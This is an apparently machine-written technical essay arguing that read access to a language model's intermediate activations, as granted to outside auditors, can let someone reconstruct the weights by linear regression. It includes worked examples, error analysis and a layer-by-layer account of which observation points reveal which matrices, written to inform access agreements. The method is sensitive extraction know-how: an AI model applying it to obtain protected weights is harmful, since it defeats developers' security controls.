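# Reconstructing model weights from read access to intermediate activations

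## What a linear layer computes and what auditors ask to see

A large language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights or parameters. Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights private, since anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Outside auditors increasingly ask for seemingly more limited access, in which they send prompts and record the values the model computes while processing them, called activations. The claim to test is that withholding the weights does not by itself keep them secret if the developer shares activations. Large parts of a model only multiply incoming activations by weights and add up the results, so a person who sees enough of the inputs and outputs may be able to work out the weights.

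### Vectors, matrices and the linear layer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and looks up a vector for each. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector, each entry of which is a weighted sum: multiply the vector's entries by the numbers in one column of the table, pair by pair, and add. A linear layer is a step that does this multiplication and may then add a fixed vector, the bias:

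*y* = *xW* + *b*

Here *x* is the input, *W* the matrix of weights, *b* the bias and *y* the output. With two inputs, the first output is *y*₁ = *x*₁*w*₁₁ + *x*₂*w*₂₁ + *b*₁. Training sets *W* and *b*, which then stay the same for every prompt. The activations *x* and *y* change from token to token because they depend on the prompt as well as the model.

### One token's path through a transformer block

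The transformer is the standard design for language models. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* (2025) describes it as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each with an attention layer, a feed-forward network and normalisation steps. A running vector for each token, the residual stream, connects the blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from this stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so the stream at any point is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far.

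Normalisation keeps the entries of a vector in a convenient range. The textbook version subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Many recent models only divide by the root mean square, and the example below does the same. (Both usually include a learned scaling factor for each entry, which the example leaves out.)

Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. To score the current token against itself and each earlier token, the layer takes the dot product of the current token's query and the other token's key, then divides by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax function converts these scores into positive shares that sum to one. The layer multiplies each value by its share, adds the results, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the output to the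 stream. Real blocks run several of these attention heads in parallel.

The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It has two linear layers with a simple non-linear function between them. In the ReLU version, that function replaces negative numbers with zero.

This example uses a prompt of two tokens, "good" and "morning", and a block with one attention head. The stream has two entries per token, (2, −2) for "good" and (3, 3) for "morning", and each query, key and value is a single number. The attention head's weights are (0.6, 0.5) for the query, (0.5, −0.5) for the key, (2, −4) for the value and (1, −0.5) for the output. In the feed-forward network, the first neuron has weights (2, 1) and bias −1, and the second has weights (−1, 2) and bias 0.5. The second linear layer multiplies the first neuron's value by (0.5, −1) and the second's by (3, 1), and adds the bias (0, 1). The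 table shows the computation for "morning".

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise "good" and "morning" | (2, −2) ÷ 2; (3, 3) ÷ 3 | (1, −1); (1, 1) |
| Query of "morning" | 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Keys of "good" and "morning" | 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5); 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) | 1; 0 |
| Values of "good" and "morning" | 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−4); 1 × 2 + 1 × (−4) | 6; −2 |
| Attention shares | softmax of 1.1 × 1 and 1.1 × 0 | 0.75; 0.25 |
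| Weighted sum of values | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−2) | 4 |
| Add attention output to the stream | (3, 3) + 4 × (1, −0.5) | (7, 1) |
| Normalise again | (7, 1) ÷ 5 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| First feed-forward layer | 1.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 − 1; 1.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 | 2; −0.5 |
| ReLU | negative value becomes zero | (2, 0) |
| Second feed-forward layer | 2 × (0.5, −1) + 0 × (3, 1) + (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Add feed-forward output to the stream | (7, 1) + (1, −1) | (8, 0) |

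After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The toy block has twenty weights, which are the same for any prompt. Everything in the right-hand column is an activation. All twenty weights are in linear layers: the query, key, value, attention output and the two halves of the feed-forward network. Softmax, ReLU and the normalisation used here have no weights. A real block has the same six kinds of matrix, only larger. With the sizes Jurafsky and Martin give for the original transformer (a stream of 512 entries, eight heads of 64 and 2,048 feed-forward neurons), the matrices of one block contain about 3.1 million weights.

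### Inspecting a model and modifying it

"Access to activations" can mean several things. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the most detailed breakdown, dividing access into sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and information about the model such as its training data. The categories for inspecting and modifying internals largely correspond to each other.

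| Object | Inspecting | Modifying |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | View the learned numbers | Change them |
| Activations and attention | View them for a given input | Change them while the model runs, for example by pasting in a head's activations from another input |
| Embeddings and residual stream | View the vectors that pass between layers | Change those vectors |
| Gradients | View the parameter updates that a chosen training objective would call for, without applying them | No counterpart |
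| Custom functions | Compute anything from the observed values and leave them as they are | Compute on them and change them in place, perhaps also returning a value |

They use "activation" in a narrower sense than the general one. For the feed-forward network, they mean each neuron's value after the non-linear function, which is (2, 0) in the example. For attention, they give the shares, 0.75 and 0.25, as the typical case. The vectors (3, 3), (7, 1) and (8, 0) belong to the residual stream, and the −0.5 that ReLU set to zero fits neither description. An agreement that grants access to "activations" without specifying further therefore leaves open which observation points it covers, meaning the places in the model where someone records values.

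A researcher can be allowed to modify a model without being allowed to inspect it. Bucknall and Trager give the example of ablation, in which a researcher sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and watches how the behaviour changes without learning the original values. Similarly, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or the model from activations, without seeing the activations themselves. One of the twelve researchers they interviewed doubted that such arrangements hide enough, since they would still reveal the number and sizes of the model's components. That would disclose real information, but far less than the weights would.

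An access agreement should distinguish between read-only access, intervention access and raw export. Read-only access lets an auditor choose prompts and record activations, including the residual stream, but not change anything. Intervention access lets an auditor alter activations during a run, with or without reading them. Raw export lets an auditor take the recorded activations off the developer's systems and do any calculation on them. A probe that runs on the developer's servers and returns an accuracy score uses activations without exporting them.

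### How reconstruction entered the audit debate

Structured access is the idea that outsiders should work with a model through a controlled interface instead of receiving a copy. Bucknall and Trager take their definition from the researcher Toby Shevlane, and it includes preventing users from reproducing the system. An interface that reveals enough to rebuild the weights fails that standard, even if it never releases the weights file. In a short passage on costs, Bucknall and Trager write that a user with comprehensive access to activations can infer the weights approximately and "without significant difficulty". They give no derivation, but they acted on the concern by leaving both inspection and modification of internals out of the research interface they recommend. They considered internals sensitive and the methods that use them immature.

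Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should get more than prompts and outputs. In their section on security, though, they write that an interface should prevent anyone from easily reconstructing the system, and that a ban on sharing weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. It is unnecessary because a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, and insufficient because other disclosures, such as the product of weights with the activations that feed into them, may allow reconstruction. They want developers to be able to object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the objection, and they call the design of suitable interfaces an open area of research.

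That concession raises a problem for one of their own categories. Casper and colleagues define "de facto white-box" access as letting an auditor run arbitrary processes on a model indirectly, but not copy its parameters. If "arbitrary" includes returning raw activations in bulk, the auditor may be able to reconstruct the parameters anyway. In that case, keeping the file on the developer's server isn't enough to meet the definition, and somebody has to engineer further protections.

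Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit requires at least black-box access (prompts in, outputs out), and they warn that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system. They rank access to weights strictly above access to output probabilities, because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities. They do not rank access to activations, but the same test applies. Anyone with the weights can compute every activation, so if the weights can also be recovered from activations, the two kinds of access belong on the same tier, and a developer who grants access to activations has in effect granted access to the weights.

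Later work repeats the concern but does not establish how hard the reconstruction is. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, want evaluators to inspect neuron activations, attention heads and the residual stream, and they list reverse engineering among the threats to remote evaluation. On their five-step scale of attacker capacity, they place querying an evaluation interface to reverse-engineer sensitive components at the lowest step and "model reverse engineering" at the fourth. The scenarios differ somewhat, but the paper supports neither rating with a calculation of what a given set of records would reveal.

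*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often still get only black-box access, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper warns, citing earlier extraction studies, that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, potentially down to its weights. Its proposed remedies include interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers, but such interfaces can still output numbers that determine those parameters.

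A developer who has agreed to "grey-box access" cannot tell from that label whether the weights are at risk, because it is unclear whether the label covers reading activations. Charnock and colleagues classify viewing inner neuron activations as grey-box access, and full access to view and change activations as white-box access. Casper and colleagues also say grey-box access can include inner activations, but their table of techniques marks interpretability work on internals as impossible at that level.

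### One product and a sum of products

The disclosure that Casper and colleagues call risky, weights multiplied by incoming activations, can be read in two ways. In the first, the interface returns every product separately, one number for each connection. In the worked example, the first feed-forward neuron receives 1.4 through a weight of 2, so the interface would return 2.8. An auditor who also knows the 1.4 can divide to get the weight from a single token. If the incoming activation is zero, the auditor needs another prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the 1.4 can still learn the ratio of the two neurons' weights, because the same input reaches the second neuron through a weight of −1 and gives −1.4, and dividing one product by the other cancels the input.

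An ordinary recording of a linear layer contains only the sum. For the first neuron, before the ReLU, the record is

1.4*w*₁ + 0.2*w*₂ + *b* = 2

and division no longer works, because one equation has three unknowns. The bias counts as an unknown like the others; Elhage and colleagues point out that one can treat it as a weight on an extra input that always equals one. The true values 2, 1 and −1 satisfy the equation, but so do 1, 3 and 0. A second prompt that sends (1, 1) into the layer rules out this rival, which predicts an output of 4 where the neuron gives 2. It does not rule out 4, 2 and −4, which fit both records. A third input, (1, −1), does: the neuron gives 0 and the rival predicts −2. Three exact records with sufficiently different inputs fix three unknowns. A layer with thousands of inputs needs thousands of records, and finding the weights that fit them all is a job for linear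 regression.

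## Solving for the weights of one layer by regression

Linear regression extends the calculation from one neuron and three records to a whole layer. It recovers every weight and bias exactly if the recorded numbers are exact and the inputs vary enough. In practice, the size of the errors in the recovered weights matters, because real records contain rounding errors and real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others.

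### The least-squares solution

Suppose an auditor records *n* tokens at a layer with *d* inputs and *m* outputs. Stack the input vectors as the rows of a matrix *X* and the output vectors as the rows of a matrix *Y*. To deal with the bias, add a column of ones to *X* and write *b* as an extra row at the bottom of *W*. With these additions *X* has *d* + 1 columns, and all the records together form a single equation:

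*Y* = *XW*

Least squares looks for the matrix *Ŵ* that minimises the sum of squared differences between *Y* and *XŴ*. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives the normal equations, in which ᵀ means swapping rows and columns:

*X*ᵀ*XŴ* = *X*ᵀ*Y*

If *X*ᵀ*X* has an inverse, the solution is

*Ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

Put *XW* in place of *Y* and the right-hand side reduces to *W*, so exact records return the exact weights.

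The inverse exists and the solution is unique exactly when *X* meets the rank condition, which is that its *d* + 1 columns are linearly independent, so *Xv* = 0 only when *v* = 0. If the condition fails, then *Xv* = 0 for some non-zero *v*. Adding any multiple of *v* to any column of *Ŵ* leaves *XŴ* unchanged, so infinitely many matrices fit the records equally well. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, and let *c* be any column of the difference between two solutions of the normal equations. Then *X*ᵀ*Xc* = 0, and multiplying by *c*ᵀ gives *c*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Xc* = 0. The left side is the squared length of *Xc*, so *Xc* = 0. The rank condition then gives *c* = 0, so the two solutions are the same.

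A matrix with *n* rows has at most *n* independent columns, so the auditor needs at least *d* + 1 tokens. A token adds no information if its input repeats an earlier one or lies on the straight line through two earlier ones. The number of outputs doesn't affect how many tokens are needed, because every output shares the same *X*. In the original transformer's first feed-forward layer, 513 tokens that each add information are enough to fix the 512 weights and the bias of all 2,048 neurons, just over a million numbers in total.

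Security researchers have made this argument before, mostly to explain why a simpler protocol would fail. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) considers organisations such as hospitals that train a model together and want to test it without revealing their models or data to each other. It defines an "equation-solving attack" as using a layer's inputs and outputs to solve for its parameters. The paper's protocol prevents the single-layer version by sending each layer's inputs and outputs to different participants. An auditor who records both has the data needed for this attack.

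*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes running most of a model on an untrusted device while a trusted computer keeps part of certain weight matrices. In the naive version, whoever controls the device sees a layer's inputs and outputs. After "sufficiently many" queries, that person can solve for the whole matrix and subtract the part already on the device to get the secret part. The rank condition gives the number of queries needed. The argument assumes the worst case, in which the non-linear function after the layer has no effect or can be inverted. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) repeats it in a formal setting where all arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime. Nothing is rounded in that setting, so the rank condition alone determines whether the attack works. In a real model, which uses rounded decimal numbers, the result also depends on rounding error.

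### A layer with four weights

Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and no bias. The first output has weights (2, −1) and the second has weights (0.5, 3). The input (1, 1) gives the outputs (1, 3.5), and the input (1, 2) gives (0, 6.5). An auditor who has only these records writes two equations for the first output:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1
*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *w*₂ = −1, and then *w*₁ = 2. For the second output, the right-hand sides are 3.5 and 6.5, which give a second weight of 3 and a first weight of 0.5, so the two tokens determine all four weights.

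If the second input is instead (1, 1.01), its first output becomes 0.99. The two inputs still point in different directions, so the rank condition holds and exact records would still give the exact weights. But if the auditor misreads 0.99 as 1.00, subtracting the equations gives 0.01*w*₂ = 0, so *w*₂ = 0 and *w*₁ = 1. An error of 0.01 in one output makes both weights wrong by 1. With the original inputs, the same error would have changed the weights very little.

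| Second input | Condition number of the inputs | First output's weights after a misreading of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 6.9 | (1.99, −0.99) |
| (1, 1.01) | 402 | (1, 0) |

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) are nearly the same, so both outputs depend almost entirely on the sum of the two weights, which the auditor still gets right. The difference between the weights affects the records so little that an error of 0.01 obscures it.

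### From noise in the records to errors in the weights

The singular value decomposition extends this to any number of inputs. It finds perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and the singular value *s*ⱼ measures the spread of the inputs along *v*ⱼ. It equals the length of the vector *Xv*ⱼ, which is the square root of the sum of the tokens' squared components along *v*ⱼ. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

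Suppose the recorded outputs are *Y* = *XW* + *E*, where *E* is noise. Putting this into the least-squares solution gives an error of (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*E*. Along the direction *v*ⱼ the error simplifies to

error along *v*ⱼ = *u*ⱼᵀ*E* / *s*ⱼ

where *u*ⱼ is *Xv*ⱼ scaled to length one. Each direction has its own error: the noise that falls on it, divided by its singular value. In the example, the badly measured direction is close to (1, −1) and has a singular value of 0.005. The misreading puts about 0.007 of noise there, and 0.007 / 0.005 is 1.4, the length of the error (−1, 1).

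If the noise is independent from token to token with standard deviation σ, the error along *v*ⱼ has standard deviation σ/*s*ⱼ. Since *s*ⱼ grows with the square root of the number of tokens, using four times as many tokens halves the error. A direction with little spread therefore takes many tokens to measure accurately, and one with no spread can't be measured at all. Overall, the relative error in an output's weights is at most the condition number times the relative error in its recorded values.

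Forming *X*ᵀ*X* squares the condition number, which can increase rounding error. Standard numerical software avoids this by decomposing *X* directly, but this doesn't remove noise that was already in the records.

### How unevenly real activations are spread

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the spread of activations in several open models, using 10 million vectors for each location. Their main statistic is the effective rank. To compute it, they scale the singular values to sum to one, compute the entropy of the scaled values and take its exponential. The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if every direction has the same spread, and is close to one if a single direction dominates.

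They summarise the residual stream's effective rank as around 90% of its width, but their detailed results for the middle layers of various models are more varied.

| Model | Text | Effective rank of the residual stream | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | General English corpus | 2,327 | 2,560 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General English corpus | 3,611 | 4,096 |
| GPT-2 | General English corpus | 656 | 768 |
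| Qwen3-8B | Chinese corpus | 3,140 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | Code from GitHub | 2,000 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-4B | General English corpus | 990 | 2,560 |

The two rows for Qwen3-8B matter most to someone assessing a request for access. The model's stream is much more lopsided on code than on general Chinese text, so an auditor's choice of prompts affects how accurately they could reconstruct the weights. A low effective rank means that some singular values are small compared with others, so estimating the weights in those directions requires more tokens or less noise. The rank condition can still hold.

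In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, all of the residual stream's singular values exceed 1% of the largest, so the condition number is below 100. Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean and left out extreme activations before measuring, so raw records would have a higher condition number. A condition number of 100 is still manageable. As a rough illustration, suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and weights of around 0.016, so that inputs of ordinary size produce outputs of about 1. Suppose also that rounding adds noise of 0.002 to each output, and that the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the direction where they vary least. With 10,000 tokens, the error in the weights along that direction is 0.002 / (√10,000 × 0.01) = 0.002, or about an eighth of a typical weight. With a million tokens, it is 0.0002, or just over 1%. Errors are up to 100 times smaller in directions where the inputs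 vary more.

Only the spread of a layer's inputs affects the regression, so the low effective rank of attention outputs is not an obstacle to recovering the output matrix that produces them. Wang and colleagues found that these outputs have an effective rank of only about 60% of the width, with a quarter of their singular values below 1% of the largest. They also found that the output matrix further compresses its input, the combined result of the attention heads, so the inputs are more evenly spread than the 60% suggests.

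The feed-forward network has a similar pattern. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models of 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and tracked the spread of the network's values. Most of the variance lies in a few directions before the non-linear function, which then spreads it more evenly by moving variance into directions that had little. The values before the function are outputs of the first feed-forward layer, so their concentration doesn't harm the regression for that layer. The values after it are inputs to the second, where an even spread helps. If a ReLU neuron stays at zero on every recorded token, its column in *X* is still zero, and the records contain no information about its outgoing weights.

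A layer's recorded inputs can cover few directions simply because too few were recorded. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026), which studies models that pass their activations through the same blocks repeatedly, measures the rank of sample inputs at one layer, meaning the number of independent directions they cover. With 50 prompts and one pass, the rank stops at about 2,919 because the sample has no more independent rows than that. Collecting inputs over 32 passes broadens their spread substantially. An assessor who sees a low rank should check the number of tokens before concluding that the layer is hard to reconstruct.

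### Large coordinates and a direction that normalisation removes

A small share of coordinates in a language model's activations are much larger than the rest, and *ADMM-Q* (2026) reports that these make the condition number high. The paper is about quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Many quantisation methods run sample text through a layer and look for coarser weights that give nearly the same outputs. This is nearly the same regression that the auditor solves, except that engineers quantising a model already have its original weights.

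*ADMM-Q* rescales each coordinate so that they all have the same overall size. An auditor can do the same and reverse the scaling after the fit, so large coordinates by themselves do very little to protect the weights. Multiplying one input by 1,000 raises the condition number but doesn't make the weights on the other inputs any harder to find. Rescaling doesn't help with (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), because the two coordinates rise and fall together. A high condition number on raw records could come from either cause, so an assessor should compute it again after rescaling.

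The first token's residual stream vector can be larger still. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied models of 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that this vector grows by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. They prove that one such vector gives the activation matrix a dominant singular value at least as large as the vector's length. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, if the first vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, a single direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the matrix's total squared size, so the matrix is close to rank one.

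The collapse into one direction offers less protection than it seems to, because it comes from one row, the first token's, which the auditor can delete. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found supporting evidence in LLaMA3 8B: when they removed the feed-forward output that makes the first vector so large, the collapse disappeared. Normalisation also brings the vector back to ordinary length before it reaches the next linear layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every prompt starts with the same special token, the first row is identical each time and the auditor gets only one equation from the first rows of a thousand prompts.

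Layer normalisation, in the version that subtracts the mean, creates a real failure of the rank condition. Subtracting the mean makes the entries of a vector sum to zero. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γᵢ and adds a learned shift βᵢ, so every input *x* to the next linear layer satisfies

Σ (*x*ᵢ − βᵢ) / γᵢ = 0

For any number *c*, adding *c*/γᵢ to each weight *w*ᵢ and subtracting *c* Σ βᵢ/γᵢ from the bias leaves the output unchanged on every prompt. In the smallest case, with two entries and no learned scale or shift, a normalised vector is always (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Regression on the records can then recover the bias and *w*₁ − *w*₂, but not *w*₁ and *w*₂ separately.

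In *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) prove that this direction has no variance for any distribution of inputs, and that normalisation by the root mean square alone creates no such direction. They checked the output of the final normalisation step in 14 models. In all nine that subtract the mean, the predicted direction matched the measured one to four decimal places before training, and it was absent in the other five. The gap makes no practical difference to an auditor, because no prompt can produce an input that varies in that direction. Every solution therefore computes the same function as the layer, though its weights may differ.

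Shirodkar and Narayanan also found that training creates further directions in which activations barely vary. The arithmetic allows variation in these directions, unlike the earlier ones, so weights that look irrelevant on the recorded text could affect the output on an unusual prompt.

### Rounding of outputs and inputs

Models usually compute in 16-bit formats. The common bfloat16 format keeps two to three significant decimal digits, so rounding changes a number by up to 0.4%. The older float16 format is more precise, with errors of up to 0.05%. In a typical 8-bit floating-point format, the error can reach 6%. An 8-bit integer format instead divides a fixed range into about 256 steps, so large coordinates make small ones less precise. If the range runs from -100 to 100, each step is about 0.8, and every entry between about -0.4 and 0.4 rounds to zero.

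Rounding errors in the outputs act as noise in *E* and mostly average out over many tokens, as in the estimate above. The effect of rounding the inputs depends on where it happens. If the log contains the same rounded numbers that the layer multiplied, the recorded inputs are exact, however coarse the format. If the logging software rounds them again to save space, *X* contains numbers that the layer never used.

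More tokens don't remove this second kind of error. Suppose the true inputs have a spread of *s* per token in some direction, and recording adds independent noise of size τ. As the number of tokens grows, the estimated weight in that direction settles not at the true value *w* but at

*w* × *s*² / (*s*² + τ²)

With a noise of 0.01, the estimated weight shrinks by a ten-thousandth in a direction with a spread of 1 and by half in a direction with a spread of 0.01. Coarse logging thus shrinks the estimated weights most in directions where the text produces the least variation, and leaves the others nearly intact. An auditor who knows the logging format can estimate τ and partly correct for this, so a developer shouldn't count the full loss as protection.

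Quantisation researchers face a related problem, because compressing a model's early layers distorts the inputs to later ones. *CMPQ* (2026) points out that the dominant methods ignore the noise in the inputs they observe. An assessor should watch for the same mistake in a reconstruction test, since a regression that ignores the noise in coarsely logged inputs will make the weights look safer than they are.

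### Truncation and ridge regression

When some singular values are too small to trust, ordinary least squares fills the corresponding directions with magnified noise. Truncation drops every direction whose singular value is below a chosen cut-off and sets the estimated weights there to zero. Ridge regression makes the change gradual by adding a penalty λ on the size of the weights:

*Ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

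Here *I* is the identity matrix. Along each direction, ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate by *s*ⱼ² / (*s*ⱼ² + λ), which is close to one where the spread is large and close to zero where it is small. This factor has the same form as the shrinkage from noisy inputs, except that the auditor chooses λ.

Work on quantisation gives an idea of typical values for λ. *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA* (2026) sets λ to 1% of the average diagonal entry of its version of *X*ᵀ*X*, which it calls the standard choice, and raises it to 5% for one layer in two models. Its matrix is harder to handle than the usual one because the method adds columns that make it singular, and the usual software can fail on it even with the 1% penalty. In the auditor's regression, a 1% penalty halves the estimated weights in any direction whose spread is a tenth of the root-mean-square spread. This is harmless for compression,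 where only the outputs matter, but an auditor who wants the weights themselves would lose real information, and so would choose a smaller λ and collect more tokens.

Both methods replace an unknown part of the answer with an assumption. In the two-by-two example with the misread output, truncating the weak direction gives weights of about (0.5, 0.5) for the first output, but the true weights are (2, −1). The estimate looks accurate on an input such as (1, 1.005), where it gives 1.000 and the layer gives 0.995, but on (1, 2) it gives 1.5 and the layer gives 0.

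### Testing a reconstruction

A good fit to the records used in the regression is weak evidence that the recovered weights are correct. With exactly *d* + 1 independent tokens, least squares fits any outputs perfectly, including random ones. The standard check is to fit the weights without some of the prompts, then compare predicted with recorded outputs on those prompts. Holding back whole prompts is better than holding back scattered tokens because activations from the same document resemble each other, as Wang and colleagues note.

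If the error on new prompts is no larger than rounding would cause, the reconstruction works on that kind of text. If the fit is good on the old prompts but poor on the new ones, the auditor has too few tokens or noise has distorted the estimate in the weak directions, and more data or a larger λ may help. If the error is large on both and the auditor has many more than *d* + 1 tokens, usually the two observation points don't enclose a single linear layer or the records are too coarse.

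An estimate can pass a test on ordinary text and still have the wrong weights, as (0.5, 0.5) did. A stricter test uses a different kind of text, such as code if the weights were fitted on English prose. Another check is to fit two separate halves of the data and compare the resulting weights direction by direction. They will agree in the directions that the records determine and differ in the others. This check needs plain least squares, because under ridge or truncation the halves may also agree because they share the same assumption. Developers testing their own interface can also compare the estimate with the true weights, leaving out the direction that layer normalisation removes, since a difference there doesn't change the output.

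### Matching the layer and recovering every weight

Whether a reconstruction has succeeded depends on its purpose. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) defines two models as equivalent on a set of inputs, to within ε and δ, if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of that set. For a single layer, the set could be the inputs that ordinary text produces, in which case the reconstruction only has to capture how the weights act on the directions those inputs commonly use. If the set is every input the layer could receive, the reconstruction has to capture how the weights act on all directions except any that the architecture rules out.

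The gap between the two goals varies across the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with versions that kept only the directions in which they varied most, then measured how much predictive performance this recovered relative to setting the activations to zero. Recovering 99% took 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. A reconstruction of a layer that reads from the stream can therefore omit few directions, even if it only has to match the model on ordinary text. This makes a usable copy harder to obtain, but ordinary prompts vary the activations enough along the required directions to measure them.

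Recovering a weight exactly requires only enough precision to tell which permitted value was stored. If a developer stores the weights in bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.016 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding an estimate to the nearest permitted value gives the stored weight exactly once the error is below half that gap. Carlini and colleagues recovered about 100,000 parameters in work on small networks, using only a model's outputs, with a largest error of around a billionth. However, they assumed 64-bit arithmetic, and records from a language model are much coarser.

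The lower standard matters to a developer worried about theft, because a copy that behaves like the original on ordinary text is already valuable to a thief. The remaining weights matter to someone who wants to know how the model behaves on unusual inputs, such as a hidden trigger phrase absent from ordinary prompts. A reconstruction from ordinary text could pass every test on held-out ordinary text and still lack the original's response to that phrase.

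## Which observation points in a transformer reveal which weights

To estimate a layer's weights by regression, an auditor needs the layer's inputs and outputs. Some observation points provide both directly, and others provide values from which the auditor can calculate them. With the rest, the auditor can at best train a copy that behaves like the original.

### Inputs and outputs of every linear layer

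If the records contain the input and output of every linear layer, the auditor can estimate each weight matrix with an independent regression. Each block of Llama-3.1-8B has seven matrices, four in attention and three in the gated feed-forward network. Of those three, one computes values, another computes gates that scale them, and the third writes the result to the residual stream. The 32 blocks require 224 regressions, plus one for the unembedding matrix. Softmax and the other non-linear steps cause no difficulty because the auditor sees the numbers on both sides of them.

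*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) compares how many inputs are enough to determine a fully connected network's weights with and without access to its hidden layers. If the activation function is smooth and one-to-one, like tanh, an observer who records every layer needs only one more input than the widest layer has neurons to determine almost any set of weights. For an observer who sees only the final outputs, the paper's guarantee requires about twice as many inputs as the network has parameters. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons each, that means 1,001 inputs when every layer is recorded and about 20 million when only the outputs are.

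To recover a layer's weights, an observer has to know the layer's inputs but doesn't have to choose them. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* for text classifiers with a private linear layer on top of a public language model, BERT. They ran the public part themselves to get the private layer's inputs, then solved for its weights by least squares. For a layer with 768 inputs, 1,536 queries gave a copy that always agreed with the original. If the owner had also fine-tuned the public part, the calculated inputs were only approximate, and agreement fell to about 82% in the better cases. An auditor who can read the real inputs doesn't need to approximate them.

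Leaving some observation points out of an agreement may protect very little, because an auditor can calculate many of the missing values. Suppose the records contain the residual stream but not the normalised vector that enters the next layer. The auditor can normalise the stream but doesn't know the learned scale for each entry. A scale of 2 followed by a weight of 3 has the same effect as a scale of 1 followed by a weight of 6, and regression on the unscaled vector returns the combined weight of 6. It also includes any learned shift in the bias.

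Subtracting the stream before each half of a block from the stream after it also gives that half's output. In the worked example, the stream is (3, 3) before attention and (7, 1) after, so the attention output is (4, −2). An auditor who sees the stream only between blocks gets the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs. If they also have the inputs to both output matrices, they can join the two inputs into one vector and solve for both matrices together. In Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 entries.

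### Queries, keys, values and attention patterns

An auditor who can read the residual stream and the queries, keys and values can solve for the query, key and value matrices. They can also calculate the attention shares and then the weighted sums of values, which are the inputs to the attention output matrix. With the residual stream after attention, they can solve for that matrix too.

Many recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. If the records contain the rotated versions, an auditor who knows the angles can reverse the rotation. Some models also normalise each query and key, which removes its length. The auditor then can't recover the overall scale of each head's query and key matrices from the records, but because of the normalisation, that scale doesn't affect the model's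 output.

Attention patterns (the shares alone) contain less information because softmax preserves only the differences between scores. The logarithm of the ratio of two shares equals the difference between their scores. In the worked example, ln(0.75 / 0.25) is 1.1, the difference between the scores 1.1 and 0. An auditor who also has the normalised stream vectors *n* gets an equation from each ratio:

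ln(*a*ᵢⱼ / *a*ᵢₗ) = *n*ᵢ*M*(*n*ⱼ − *n*ₗ)ᵀ

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that token *i* gives to token *j*, and *M* is the head's query matrix times its transposed key matrix, divided by the square root of the dimension of the query vectors. The equation is linear in the entries of *M*, so regression recovers *M* but not the two matrices separately. With RoPE, *M* is different for each distance between tokens. The equations stay linear but have many more unknowns.

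Rounding a share to bfloat16 shifts its logarithm by only about 0.004, but if an interface displays shares to two decimal places, many become zero and their ratios are lost.

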